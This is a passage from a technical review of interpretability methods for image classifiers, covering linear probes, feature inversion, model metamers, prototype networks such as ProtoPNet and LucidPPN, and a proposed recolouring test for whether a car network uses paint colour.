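### Comparing trained and untrained networks

A successful probe does not show that training taught the network to record a feature. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can read almost any smoothly varying property of the input from a network with random weights, if the network produces enough numbers. They probed DINOv3, a recent image encoder, for the positions of people and animals in scenes they had drawn. The probe accounted for 88% of the variation in position with the trained weights and 33% with random weights.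 Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the figure for random weights to 66%.

Li and colleagues' claim is about what the network learned, so probes on an untrained car network would help to test it. If paint colour was easier to read before training than afterwards, training had suppressed it. If it was equally easy, the uniform prototypes would be poor evidence that the encoder had learned to discard colour.

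Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the code from the positions, which accounted for 18% of the variance in the trained network's code and 2% in the untrained network's. This measurement is especially useful for prototype networks because they classify by distance, and the average squared distance between two codes is twice their total variance. If paint accounted for 1% of the variance in the car codes, it would contribute about 1% of the average squared distance between two cars' codes, even if a probe could identify every paint perfectly.

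The two measurements can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, the probe's score rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of the code's variance that the positions explained fell from 26% to 17%.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Suppose a code has two numbers. The codes of red cars lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and those of blue cars around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. A linear probe divides the plane with a straight line, and no line puts more than about two thirds of the cars on the correct side. Yet the code determines the colour exactly, because the codes of blue cars are twice as far from the centre.

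A prototype at the centre would separate the two colours perfectly, because its squared distance would be 1 to every red car and 4 to every blue one. Li and colleagues' network could therefore use information that a linear probe misses. Adding ‖*z*‖² to the probe's inputs fixes this. Every squared distance to a prototype is the sum of ‖*z*‖², a weighted sum of the code's numbers and a constant, so a linear probe with this extra input can reproduce any score the network could compute from the code.

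Chen and colleagues found a case where a linear probe missed information in Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, two models that connect an image encoder to a language model. After the combined model was trained, a linear probe on the encoder's output, averaged over the image, was much worse at identifying objects. But probes on later stages identified the objects well again. Those stages receive the image only through the encoder, so its output must still have contained the information. Either a linear probe could not read the information in that form, or averaging over the image had hidden it.

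A probe can also fail for lack of data. The car code has 1,690 numbers, but the training set has only 169 car models, so a probe could easily fit chance patterns in those models and do badly on new ones. Repainting every car many times would provide more examples. A more flexible probe may find what a linear one misses, but its failure would rule out only the patterns it could have learned from the data.

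### Irrelevant features that survive training

Recording colour is useful in general-purpose encoders such as DINOv3, since some of their users will need it. The car network only had to identify angles and redraw the cars. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether classifiers with a single task keep features that are irrelevant to it. They drew 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They then trained two standard classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these features while the other two varied independently of it. Each task had seven classes, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

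Linear probes could decode colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of the untrained networks. Colour was the easiest, with perfect accuracy from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and texture was the hardest. Training a network to classify images by one feature made the other two harder to decode than they were before training, but the probes still did better than chance. In AlexNet, the irrelevant features became harder to decode with each successive layer.

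The researchers repeated the experiment with large letters made up of small copies of another letter, where chance accuracy was 4.3%. Probes identified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and with about 25% accuracy from an untrained ResNet-50. As before, training a network to classify one letter made the other harder to decode but did not remove it.

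These results make it unlikely that the car code lost colour completely. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had no decoder, so keeping irrelevant features did not reduce their loss, whereas recording paint colour would have greatly reduced the car network's reconstruction loss, even if R2 worked against it.

In one experiment from the same study, shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly. Shape was much easier than texture to read from the trained networks, and texture was harder to read from AlexNet's last convolutional layer than before training. The clothes could therefore lack texture because the network lost it in training, even if stripes and weave identified the garment as reliably as its outline did.

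Networks may even rely more on a less reliable feature if it is easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on lists of zeros and ones containing an easy feature and a hard one. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. Probes could then barely recover the hard feature, and non-linear probes did only slightly better. If the same happens with clothes, we can't reliably tell from the features a network records which features are most useful for the task.

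Some current encoders keep information about texture until late in the network. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) describes a test with 900 images in nine groups. The images in each group were alike in one simple property, such as roughness of texture. In the early layers of every network, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours came from the same group. DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images, remained strongly sensitive to these properties until their late layers. The late-layer neighbours of one example image all had outdoor backgrounds, mostly grass of similar texture. Counting neighbours is a better guide than a probe to how a prototype network would behave, because such a network also classifies by nearness.

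de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, also compared neighbours, but between networks. Three transformers largely agreed on which textures were alike, even for simple black-and-white patterns, but hardly agreed at all on random noise. Such agreement would be hard to explain unless each network recorded something about the patterns. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, agreed with the transformers only weakly on the simple patterns and more closely on photographs of real textures.

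### Generating images that share a code

A probe tests only the features for which the researcher has labels, whereas inversion can reveal features that nobody thought to label. Inversion is meant to sample from all the images that share a given code. If the samples for one code include red, blue and white cars, the code does not specify the colour. If every sample is red, either the code specifies red or the generator has learned that such cars are usually red.

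A decoder trained with squared error cannot provide this comparison, because it returns one average picture for each code. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) instead used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They guided it with the grid of features from a classifier's last layer before the classifier averages them over the image. Different starting noise gives different images for the same features.

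The researchers applied the method to 10,000 photographs and three classifiers. Images generated from the features of the newer networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, closely matched the originals in colour and fine detail, although neither had been trained to reconstruct images. Images from the older ResNet50 usually had the right content in the right place, but their colours and textures were much less accurate. The researchers attribute the discrepancy mainly to a difference between the networks' features.

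The generator may instead have failed to use colour information that was in the code. One can check this by passing the generated images back through the classifier and comparing their features with those of the originals. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the two sets of features point in exactly the same direction. The typical value was 0.61 for ConvNeXt, 0.57 for SwinV2 and 0.40 for ResNet50. The generated images therefore did not have the same code as the originals, so the wrong colours in ResNet50's images do not prove that its features do not specify colour. A colour probe on those features would help to show whether they do.

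The generator also needs the whole grid of features. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged the features over the image first, the classifier's top prediction was the same for the generated image and the original in 18% to 23% of cases, compared with 63% to 81% for the full grid. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) presented an earlier diffusion method that used averaged features. For the car network, inversion should use all 13 × 13 positions.

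*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes a generator that reverses an encoder one segment at a time. It samples at each stage because many inputs lead to the same output, and it switches to an ordinary decoder only at a shallow level that still contains image detail. In the paper's tests of the encoder's features, searches for similar photographs with shallow features returned images with matching colour and texture, while searches with deep features more often returned images of the same class.

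Before these generators existed, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, trained invertible networks to separate the information in a classifier's code from the remaining variation in the images. Keeping the code fixed and changing the rest produces different images, and the differences between them show what the classifier has learned to ignore.

### Colour in the last layer of AlexNet

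A single average picture can be enough to show that the code retains colour, if its colours match those of the original image. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to produce such pictures from the upper layers of AlexNet, including the last one, which contains only a score for each of 1,000 classes. The decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of objects even from the class scores, although in principle these layers need not preserve any information about colour.

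The researchers then changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make the apple green or blue. The decoder reproduced each colour from the class probabilities. The quality of the decoded pictures depended little on the five highest probabilities, so most of the information was in the small probabilities of the other classes.

The decoder received only the scores, so the scores for the red and blue apples must have differed. A similar experiment could test whether the car network's eleven class probabilities depend on paint. They must if a probe can use them to predict the paint of randomly repainted cars. If the probe failed, the result would be less informative, for the same reasons as before.

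### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. *MAME* (2025) gives the classic example of human colour vision. The eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical.

Feather and colleagues produced metamers for neural networks by adjusting an artificial image until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a real one, then asked people to classify the results. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that people could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Training the networks to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs improved recognition most, but did not make the metamers fully recognisable.

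Many of these invariances are specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that an image optimised to match the original in several convolutional networks at once can look natural and recognisable, even when they are matched at a late layer. The same approach did not produce recognisable images for groups of transformers.

Unlike a failed probe, a metamer can provide evidence that information is missing from the code. If two images have exactly the same code, nothing computed from the code can distinguish them. But a noise-like metamer differs from the original in almost every respect, so it provides little evidence about colour in particular. To test for colour in the car network, the search for a metamer would have to vary only the paint.

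The codes also have to match closely. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their trained decoder with an earlier method by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which searches for an image whose features approximately match the original's. For AlexNet's higher layers, the search gave sharper pictures but completely lost the original colours, whereas the decoder recovered them from the same layers. Colour evidently affected the features too little for the search to reproduce it. A supposed metamer of a red car is therefore evidence about whether the code keeps the car's colour only if its code is much closer to the original's than the code of a blue copy is.

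### Colour that the code contains and the classifier ignores

Probes and inversion show what the code contains, but a feature in the code need not affect the decision. A result in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) can be used to construct an example. The researchers swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and compared the codes that an encoder called SigLIP2 produced before and after the swap. A single distance-preserving matrix *Q* approximately described the change at every position. When they applied *Q* to the codes of new photographs, the decoded pictures looked almost the same as reconstructions of photographs with swapped colours, so SigLIP2's codes clearly contain the difference between red and blue.

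Suppose a car encoder behaved in exactly this way, and swapping red and blue left every prototype unchanged, so that *Qp*<sub>j</sub> = *p*<sub>j</sub>. A prototype halfway between the code of a red car and that of its blue copy would satisfy this condition. Since *Q* preserves distances,

‖*Qz* − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖ = ‖*Qz* − *Qp*<sub>j</sub>‖ = ‖*z* − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖.

The red car and its blue copy would be equally far from every prototype, so they would receive the same probabilities whatever the weights, but a probe could still distinguish them perfectly.

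*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) measures separately whether encoders record how a photograph was taken and processed, including the camera model and the strength of JPEG compression, and whether this information affects classification. To measure the effect, the researchers classify each photograph by its nearest labelled examples. In one run, only the examples of the correct class have the same processing as the test photograph. In the second, only the examples of other classes do. The difference in accuracy between the runs measures how much the processing affects the classification.

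## Changing the image to test what a prototype responds to

A probe can show that a code contains colour, but not whether the classifier uses it. To test that, researchers change the colour in the image, keep everything else fixed and measure how the output changes. They have done this mainly with ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that shows each prototype as a patch of a real photograph. These patches show the photograph's colours even when those colours have no effect on the decision.

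### What a photographic patch leaves open

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head had a similarity score of 3.954, while the best match for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The patches show the colour, markings and shape of the head together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which of these made the difference.

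Training slightly narrows what a prototype might respond to. The loss includes a separation cost, which pushes the region codes of each image away from the prototypes of other species, so a prototype that matched every brown wing would raise the loss. But two species often differ in several ways, and a prototype could reduce the loss by responding to any of these differences.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities by altering the photographs. They trained a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, and it classified 78.3% of the test images correctly. They made five altered copies of each photograph. One had a different hue, one lower saturation and one lower contrast. For the fourth, they shifted the pixels along a sine wave to distort shapes, and for the fifth, they used a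 denoising filter to smooth away fine texture.

For prototype *j*, image *k* and alteration *i*, the importance of the altered feature is the fall in similarity:

φ<sub>local</sub>(*i*, *j*, *k*) = *g*<sub>jk</sub> − *ĝ*<sub>ijk</sub>

Here *g*<sub>jk</sub> is the similarity between the prototype and the original image, and *ĝ*<sub>ijk</sub> is the similarity after the alteration. Both are measured at the same region of the image, because ProtoPNet could otherwise match the prototype to a different region after the alteration, which would hide part of the drop in similarity.

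To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these scores over all the training images and weight each image by its original similarity:

φ<sub>global</sub>(*i*, *j*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> φ<sub>local</sub>(*i*, *j*, *k*) *g*<sub>jk</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *g*<sub>jk</sub>

The weights matter because most photographs do not contain the part the prototype represents. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 4 with one photograph and 0.1 with each of nine others, and a change of hue lowers the 4 to 3 but leaves the others unchanged. The unweighted average drop is 0.1, which makes hue look unimportant. The weighted average drop is 4/4.9, or about 0.82.

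A drastic change of hue would matter more than a faint change of texture, so the researchers adjusted each alteration until it moved the network's code by the same average distance, 0.0002. They chose this value by experiment, so that people could clearly see the changes but the altered images would stay close to the originals in the code.

### Red feet and red eyes

Most of the global scores were positive, meaning that weakening a feature usually lowered the similarity. The scores for saturation and contrast were small and differed little between prototypes. Those for shape, texture and especially hue varied widely, so some prototypes depended strongly on hue and others hardly at all.

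One prototype's patch shows webbed red feet. Its score was high for hue and low for shape, suggesting that it stands for red feet, though a person might take it to stand for webbed feet. The test photographs of other species that matched the prototype best also supported "red feet". The most vivid colour in a patch can also be almost irrelevant to the prototype. Another patch shows a red eye, but its score for hue was rather low, and its best matches among other species had dark and light stripes around the eye, whatever the eye's colour.

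Prototypes that look alike can respond to different features. Four prototypes for the white pelican show much the same thing, but in one test photograph two depended mainly on hue, one on texture, and one on shape and contrast. Nauta and colleagues also found 93 pairs of prototypes from the same species whose codes were almost identical. Importance scores were similar within most pairs but differed considerably in a few.

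### What the importance scores measure

Because the researchers matched the alterations by their effect on the code, the scores can show that one prototype depends on hue more than another does, but not that the whole network is insensitive to hue. If the encoder were barely sensitive to hue, the researchers would have had to shift the hue much further to move the code by 0.0002, and hue might then have looked as important as texture. The size of the shift needed would be better evidence of insensitivity. The hue changed by at most a tenth of the colour circle, which turned red feet slightly orange or pink. A prototype might respond to feet of those colours but not to green feet.

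The scores also depend on how good the original match was, because ProtoPNet's similarity is a logarithm that rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. Adding 0.1 to a squared distance of 0.01 lowers the similarity from about 4.6 to 2.3, while adding 0.1 to a squared distance of 1 lowers it only from 0.69 to 0.65.

A lower similarity to one prototype does not necessarily change the prediction either. At the start of training, Chen and colleagues set each prototype's weight to 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, so the weights for each species have the same sum. If a change of hue lowered all 2,000 similarities by the same amount, the probabilities would not change, just as a shared colour term cancels in Li and colleagues' network when the row sums are equal.

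Nauta and colleagues recomputed the global scores from the test photographs to check that they did not depend on the choice of images. They compared the two sets with Welch's t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages, and reported p-values below 3.5<sup>−11</sup> (presumably 3.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>) as a sign that the sets did not differ. P-values that small would be strong evidence that the sets did differ, though with 2,000 prototypes even a trivial difference can produce them. It would be more useful to report how closely the two scores for each prototype agree.

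Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, object that a statement such as "color is important" leaves open which colour. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, make the same complaint about texture, and they address it by showing several patches for each prototype. They replace the prototype's single point with a ball in the code space and display training patches whose codes lie inside it. If those patches share a shade of blue but little else, the reader can infer that the prototype responds to that shade.

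Every code inside the ball receives exactly the same similarity, so differences between those codes don't affect the prototype's score. For example, a patch with red feet and one with orange feet get the same score if both of their codes are in the ball. Other prototypes may still respond to the difference, so the prediction can change.

### Noise and compression

People can interpret a patch only if the network's similarity scores largely match their own sense of which patches look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people, and whether ProtoPNet gives high similarity scores to patches that people find similar.

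For the first question, they searched for faint noise that would move a prototype's best match to the wrong part of a bird. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but matched the stomach in the noisy copy with an even higher similarity. The network still classified the bird correctly, so the wrong match could not be detected from its accuracy.

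The researchers then repeated the search on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and in 93.0% for one built on the larger ResNet-34. Training the networks on noisy images of this kind cut the success rates to 34% for ResNet-18 and 27% for ResNet-34, but accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8% respectively.

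The other experiment used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail that people seldom notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, left those of the other 100 unchanged, and trained three networks on the combined set. The networks classified 80% to 82% of the test photographs correctly when these followed the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% when none were compressed. The similarity to the best-matching prototypes also fell sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same to people. Different prototypes became the best matches, so the similarities did not all fall equally, which could have left the comparison between classes unchanged.

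Compression was a useful clue to the species in these training data. The networks' prototypes for the affected species were patches of compressed photographs and contained traces of the compression, but nothing in a patch would lead a reader to look for them. A prototype's picture can therefore fail to reveal a feature that many predictions depend on. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed each training photograph at random half of the time, compression no longer indicated the species, and accuracy stayed between 74% and 78% with or without it.

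Neither experiment measures how often ordinary photographs mislead readers. The researchers found the noise by deliberately searching for failures, and they planted the link between compression and species themselves. They point out that a similar link could arise by accident when training images come from several sources. They describe their paper as a call for caution, not a rejection of prototypes.

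Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how stable prototype matches are under random noise. They drew a box around each prototype's best match, recorded which labelled parts of the bird lay inside, and added noise to the photograph. They counted the match as stable only if exactly the same parts lay in the box afterwards. The measure is strict, since a small shift that leaves one leg outside the box counts as a failure. ProtoPNet's matches were stable in 54% to 60% of cases, depending on the underlying network. A redesigned network reached 64% to 72% and was also more accurate than ProtoPNet, so greater stability need not reduce accuracy, although it did in Hoffmann and colleagues' training with noise.

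### The dispute over texture

Experiments on ordinary classifiers show how much the results can depend on how researchers change the image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed features from images. Networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. The poor results were hard to interpret because the networks had never seen such images in training and might have failed for that reason alone.

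The researchers therefore used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and recorded which of the two a network named. Among answers that matched either one, ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time and people chose it 96% of the time. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs restyled after random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The preference for texture evidently came more from the training images than from the network's design.

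Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the transferred surfaces also contain colour and pieces of outline, and that they cover the background as well as the object. They returned to removing one feature at a time, with milder changes, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

| Feature removed | How | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with modern training | People |
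|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of squares | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of squares | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | Smoothing that preserves edges | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | Converting to greyscale | 92% | 95% | 99.9% |

By this measure, ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. The low figure for local shape may be partly an artefact of shuffling, which creates a grid of false edges. The researchers acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind.

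The two findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Suppose a network adds up its evidence, and in an ordinary photograph the cat's shape contributes 2 to the log-odds of "cat" against "elephant" and its fur contributes 3. With the fur smoothed away, the total is 2, and with the shape destroyed it is 3, so the network classifies the image correctly both times. If the cat has an elephant's skin, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the network classifies it as an elephant. The network can therefore recognize a cat without its texture, even though texture outweighs shape when the two conflict.

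Removing a feature is therefore not enough to show that a network ignores it. ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale images, but it might still misclassify objects shown in the wrong colours. A test of Li and colleagues' claim has to show the car in other colours as well as in greyscale.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise further objections to the conflict images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When 88 people tried to name the texture in such images, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The paper also criticises Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture.

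Kim and colleagues built a test that shows shape and texture in separate images and scores how highly the network ranks the right answer among all its classes. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The balance may partly reflect the choice of classes, because the researchers chose ten that people recognise by shape and ten by texture.

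### A recolouring test for the car network

Li and colleagues' car network allows a cleaner experiment, because its images are renderings of 3D models. With the models, a researcher could render each test car again in different paint and keep its shape, angle, lighting, windows and lamps exactly as they were. Twelve paints for each of the 154 test images would give 1,848 new images. For each repainted copy *T*(*x*) of an image *x*, the researcher would record:

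1. the movement of the code, Δ = *f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*), and its squared length ‖Δ‖²
2. the change in each of the eleven squared distances, δ<sub>j</sub> = ‖*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖² − ‖*f*(*x*) − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖²
3. the change in the log-odds of the correct angle *k* against every other angle *l*, Σ<sub>j</sub> (*W*<sub>kj</sub> − *W*<sub>lj</sub>) δ<sub>j</sub>
4. whether the predicted angle changes.

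These measurements follow the calculation from the encoder to the decision, so they would show where the effect of colour disappears, if it does. If the code hardly moves, the encoder has discarded most of the colour. If the code moves a long way but all eleven distances change by the same amount, the code contains colour, but its effect on the decision nearly cancels because the row sums of the weights Li and colleagues print for the cars are almost equal. Unequal changes would affect the decision much more.

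The number of changed predictions is the easiest result to understand, but like accuracy, it misses drops in certainty too small to change a prediction. It should include changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. If repainting caused five of each, accuracy would still be 144 out of 154, even though ten predictions had changed.

### Comparing new paint with a 15° turn

A code movement of 5 or a log-odds change of 0.3 is hard to judge without a comparison. The natural one is a turn of 15°, the smallest change of angle that the network has to recognise. The test set contains 140 pairs of neighbouring views, ten for each car model. The researcher would take the same measurements for these pairs and compare the effects on the log-odds between the same two angles.

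Three invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Code movement from repainting, relative to a turn | Log-odds change from repainting, relative to a turn | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | The encoder discards nearly all the colour. |
| 80% | 1% | The code contains colour, but the decisions barely depend on it. |
| 80% | 60% | The decisions depend on colour, even if all the prototypes look the same. |

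Only the last result would contradict Li and colleagues' claim that colour is unimportant to the network. The other two would support it, but for different reasons.

### Separating hue from brightness

Replacing red paint with blue usually changes the brightness too. Pach and colleagues convert colours to grey with the standard formula 0.299*r* + 0.587*g* + 0.114*b*, where *r*, *g* and *b* are the red, green and blue values. The result approximates how bright a colour looks to people. Pure red has a brightness of 0.30 by this formula and pure blue only 0.11. If the network's answer changed, either the new hue or the lower brightness could be the cause.

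The test therefore needs two series of paints. The first varies in hue but not brightness. For example, it could include a red of (0.8, 0, 0) and a green of (0, 0.41, 0), which both have a brightness of about 0.24. The second consists of shades of a single hue, from nearly black to nearly white.

The second series should include paints slightly darker than the background, equal to it and slightly lighter. The two-pixel network described earlier was right about every car darker than the background and wrong about every lighter one, so a test with only dark paints would not have revealed its errors. If the car network also relied on whether the car was darker or lighter than the background, the log-odds for the correct angle would fall as the paint approached the background's brightness and keep falling as it became lighter still. But if the network responded only to the strength of the contrast,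 the log-odds would rise again once the paint was clearly lighter than the background.

When a car matches the background, part of its outline disappears, so any classifier might misjudge its angle. To check whether this explains the original network's errors, the researcher could train a second copy of the network on cars in random paints and test it on the same images. If the second network found the right angle, the images would still contain enough information, and the original network's errors would be due to how it uses brightness.

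### Unnatural images and uneven results

Repainting could also change the output for reasons that have little to do with colour itself. A fluorescent green car may change the code a lot because the training data contained nothing like it, much as networks trained only on photographs failed on silhouettes. The main test should therefore use paints that occur in the training set, with results for unfamiliar paints reported separately. Both results are useful because a network could be insensitive to all familiar paints and still fail on a new one.

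Without the 3D models, a researcher would have to edit the pixels. Rotating the hue of the whole image also recolours the lamps, and an imprecise selection of the bodywork leaves a rim of old paint. As a simple control, the researcher can repaint each car in its own colour with the same software. Any effect of this repainting comes from the editing, not the colour. Hoffmann and colleagues' results are also a reason to save the original and edited images in the same format with the same compression.

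The average effect can be small even when the effect on a few classes is strong. If repainting changed the log-odds by 2.2 at one angle and by 0 at the other ten, the average change would be 0.2. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel, so the average should use their absolute size.

Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found considerable variation between them. In 88% of them, removing local shape did more harm than removing texture, but classes such as zebra and spider's web depended unusually little on local shape. The kind of image also made a large difference. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on aerial images relied more on texture.

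The researcher should therefore report the car results for each angle separately, although there are only 14 test cars at each. If repainting changed the prediction for none of those 14, it could still change it for up to 19% of similar cars, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing more car models would narrow this range, but trying more paints on the same 14 cars would not.

The clothes need a different experiment because the network has only received grey images of them. A researcher could smooth away the stripes inside the outline of a striped shirt and add stripes to a plain one, then record the same four measurements. Collars are harder to test because adding one to a T-shirt may turn it into what people would call a shirt, in which case the prediction should change. People would have to label the edited garments first, so that the test included only those whose correct class hadn't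 changed.

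## Networks that keep colour apart from shape

A recolouring test measures how an existing network treats colour. Researchers can also design a network in which colour affects the decision only through a separate path, so that they can measure its contribution directly. Pach and colleagues did this for prototypes of image parts with LucidPPN, a network that has one branch for a greyscale copy of each photograph and another for its colours.

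### A grey branch and a colour branch

The grey branch is a convolutional network. For each class and each part of the object, such as a bird's head or belly, it produces a 28 × 28 map. The value at each position, between 0 and 1, measures how well that position matches the prototype for the part. A prototype in this network is therefore an output map, not a stored code, and people interpret it by looking at the training patches that score highest on it.

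The colour branch receives the photograph shrunk to the same 28 × 28 grid. Its output at each position depends only on that pixel's red, green and blue values, so it can't respond to outlines or stripes. It also produces one map per class and part, and the network multiplies the two branches' maps position by position. The highest product is the score for the part, and the average over the parts is the score for the class.

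In one example with four parts, a photograph of a lazuli bunting has grey scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for its own species and colour scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. Multiplying the two scores for each part gives 0.90, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.72, which average 0.86. If the colour branch gave every prototype the same value at every position, it would scale all the class scores equally and leave their order unchanged. A shared colour distance can similarly cancel out of the ranking in Li and colleagues' network.

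Two training choices affect how to read the results. Pach and colleagues use outlines from another network, PDiscoNet, to make the first prototype of every species represent the same body part, the second another, and so on. They also train the grey branch to classify as well as it can on its own, so the colour branch's contribution is what colour adds beyond what the grey branch achieves with shape and texture.

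LucidPPN explains a prototype by displaying the five grey patches with the highest grey scores, the five colour patches with the highest products, and a bar of colours sampled from the ten patches with the highest products. A reader comparing two species can see, for example, that their heads have similar shapes but different colours.

The bar shows the colours that occur in the patches, which may include some background. A more direct method is to feed colours straight into the colour branch. In the 2024 version of their paper, Pach and colleagues tried 125 evenly spaced colours and counted how many scored below 0.5. The same procedure could list which colours a prototype accepts, without photographs. It would not work for Li and colleagues' car network, because its encoder processes colour and shape together.

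### Accuracy with and without colour

Pach and colleagues tested LucidPPN on 200 species of bird, 196 car models, 120 breeds of dog and 102 kinds of flower. They compared it with PIP-Net and with a single-branch network, which has the same design as the grey branch and the same training on parts but receives colour photographs:

| Network | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN, grey branch only | 80.4% | 91.7% | 78.6% | 93.6% |
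| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.8% | 91.7% | 78.9% | 95.3% |
| Single branch with colour | 86.6% | 91.9% | 82.7% | 95.6% |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 80.8% | 91.8% |

Adding the colour branch helped with birds and flowers but not with cars. Pach and colleagues attribute the result for cars to the same car model coming in several colours. The gain for dogs was small, about the size of the variation between training runs.

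The single-branch network beat the grey branch by 6.2 percentage points on birds, which suggests that colour helps more than LucidPPN's gain of 1.4 points indicates. One likely reason for the gap is that neither of LucidPPN's branches can detect a shape defined only by a difference in colour. A red patch on an equally bright green wing disappears in the greyscale copy, and the colour branch registers the red but not the shape of the patch. Keeping colour apart from shape makes the explanation clearer but discards information about how the two fit together.

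For cars, the single-branch network did only 0.2 points better than the grey branch, which is good evidence that naming a car model hardly requires colour. Even so, a network that receives colour may still use it.

The branches also don't completely separate colour from shape. A black car and a white car look very different in greyscale, so the grey branch can respond to the difference in paint. The colour branch receives brightness as well as hue. When Pach and colleagues gave it only the hue, accuracy on flowers averaged 94.1%, compared with 95.0% for full colour and 93.6% for the grey branch alone. Much of the colour branch's benefit for flowers apparently came from brightness or vividness.

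The grey branch still mixes shape, texture and contrast, which Pach and colleagues describe as a significant limitation. The design would therefore not help with Li and colleagues' clothing prototypes, which are already grey. It is still unclear whether their network uses stripes and collars or only outlines.

### Birds and sports cars in the wrong colours

Pach and colleagues then rotated the hues of the bird photographs at random and rescaled each pixel to keep its brightness the same:

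| Network | Original colours | Rotated hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN, grey branch only | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The grey branch's accuracy stays steady by design, because the rotation hardly changes its input, so this result is mainly a check on the rotation. The rotation cannot always preserve brightness exactly within the normal range of pixel values, since pure yellow is much brighter than pure blue, but any mismatch evidently had little effect on accuracy.

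In LucidPPN, the colour branch raised accuracy by 1.6 points on images with their original colours. When the hues were rotated, it lowered accuracy by 8.6 points compared with using the grey branch alone. This is partly because the network multiplies the two branches' scores. If a recoloured bird has a grey score of 0.9 and a colour score of 0.1 for its own species, and scores of 0.3 and 0.9 for another, the products are 0.09 and 0.27. The network therefore chooses the wrong species despite the strong match in shape. Its decisions depend on colour much more than the 1.6-point gain suggests.

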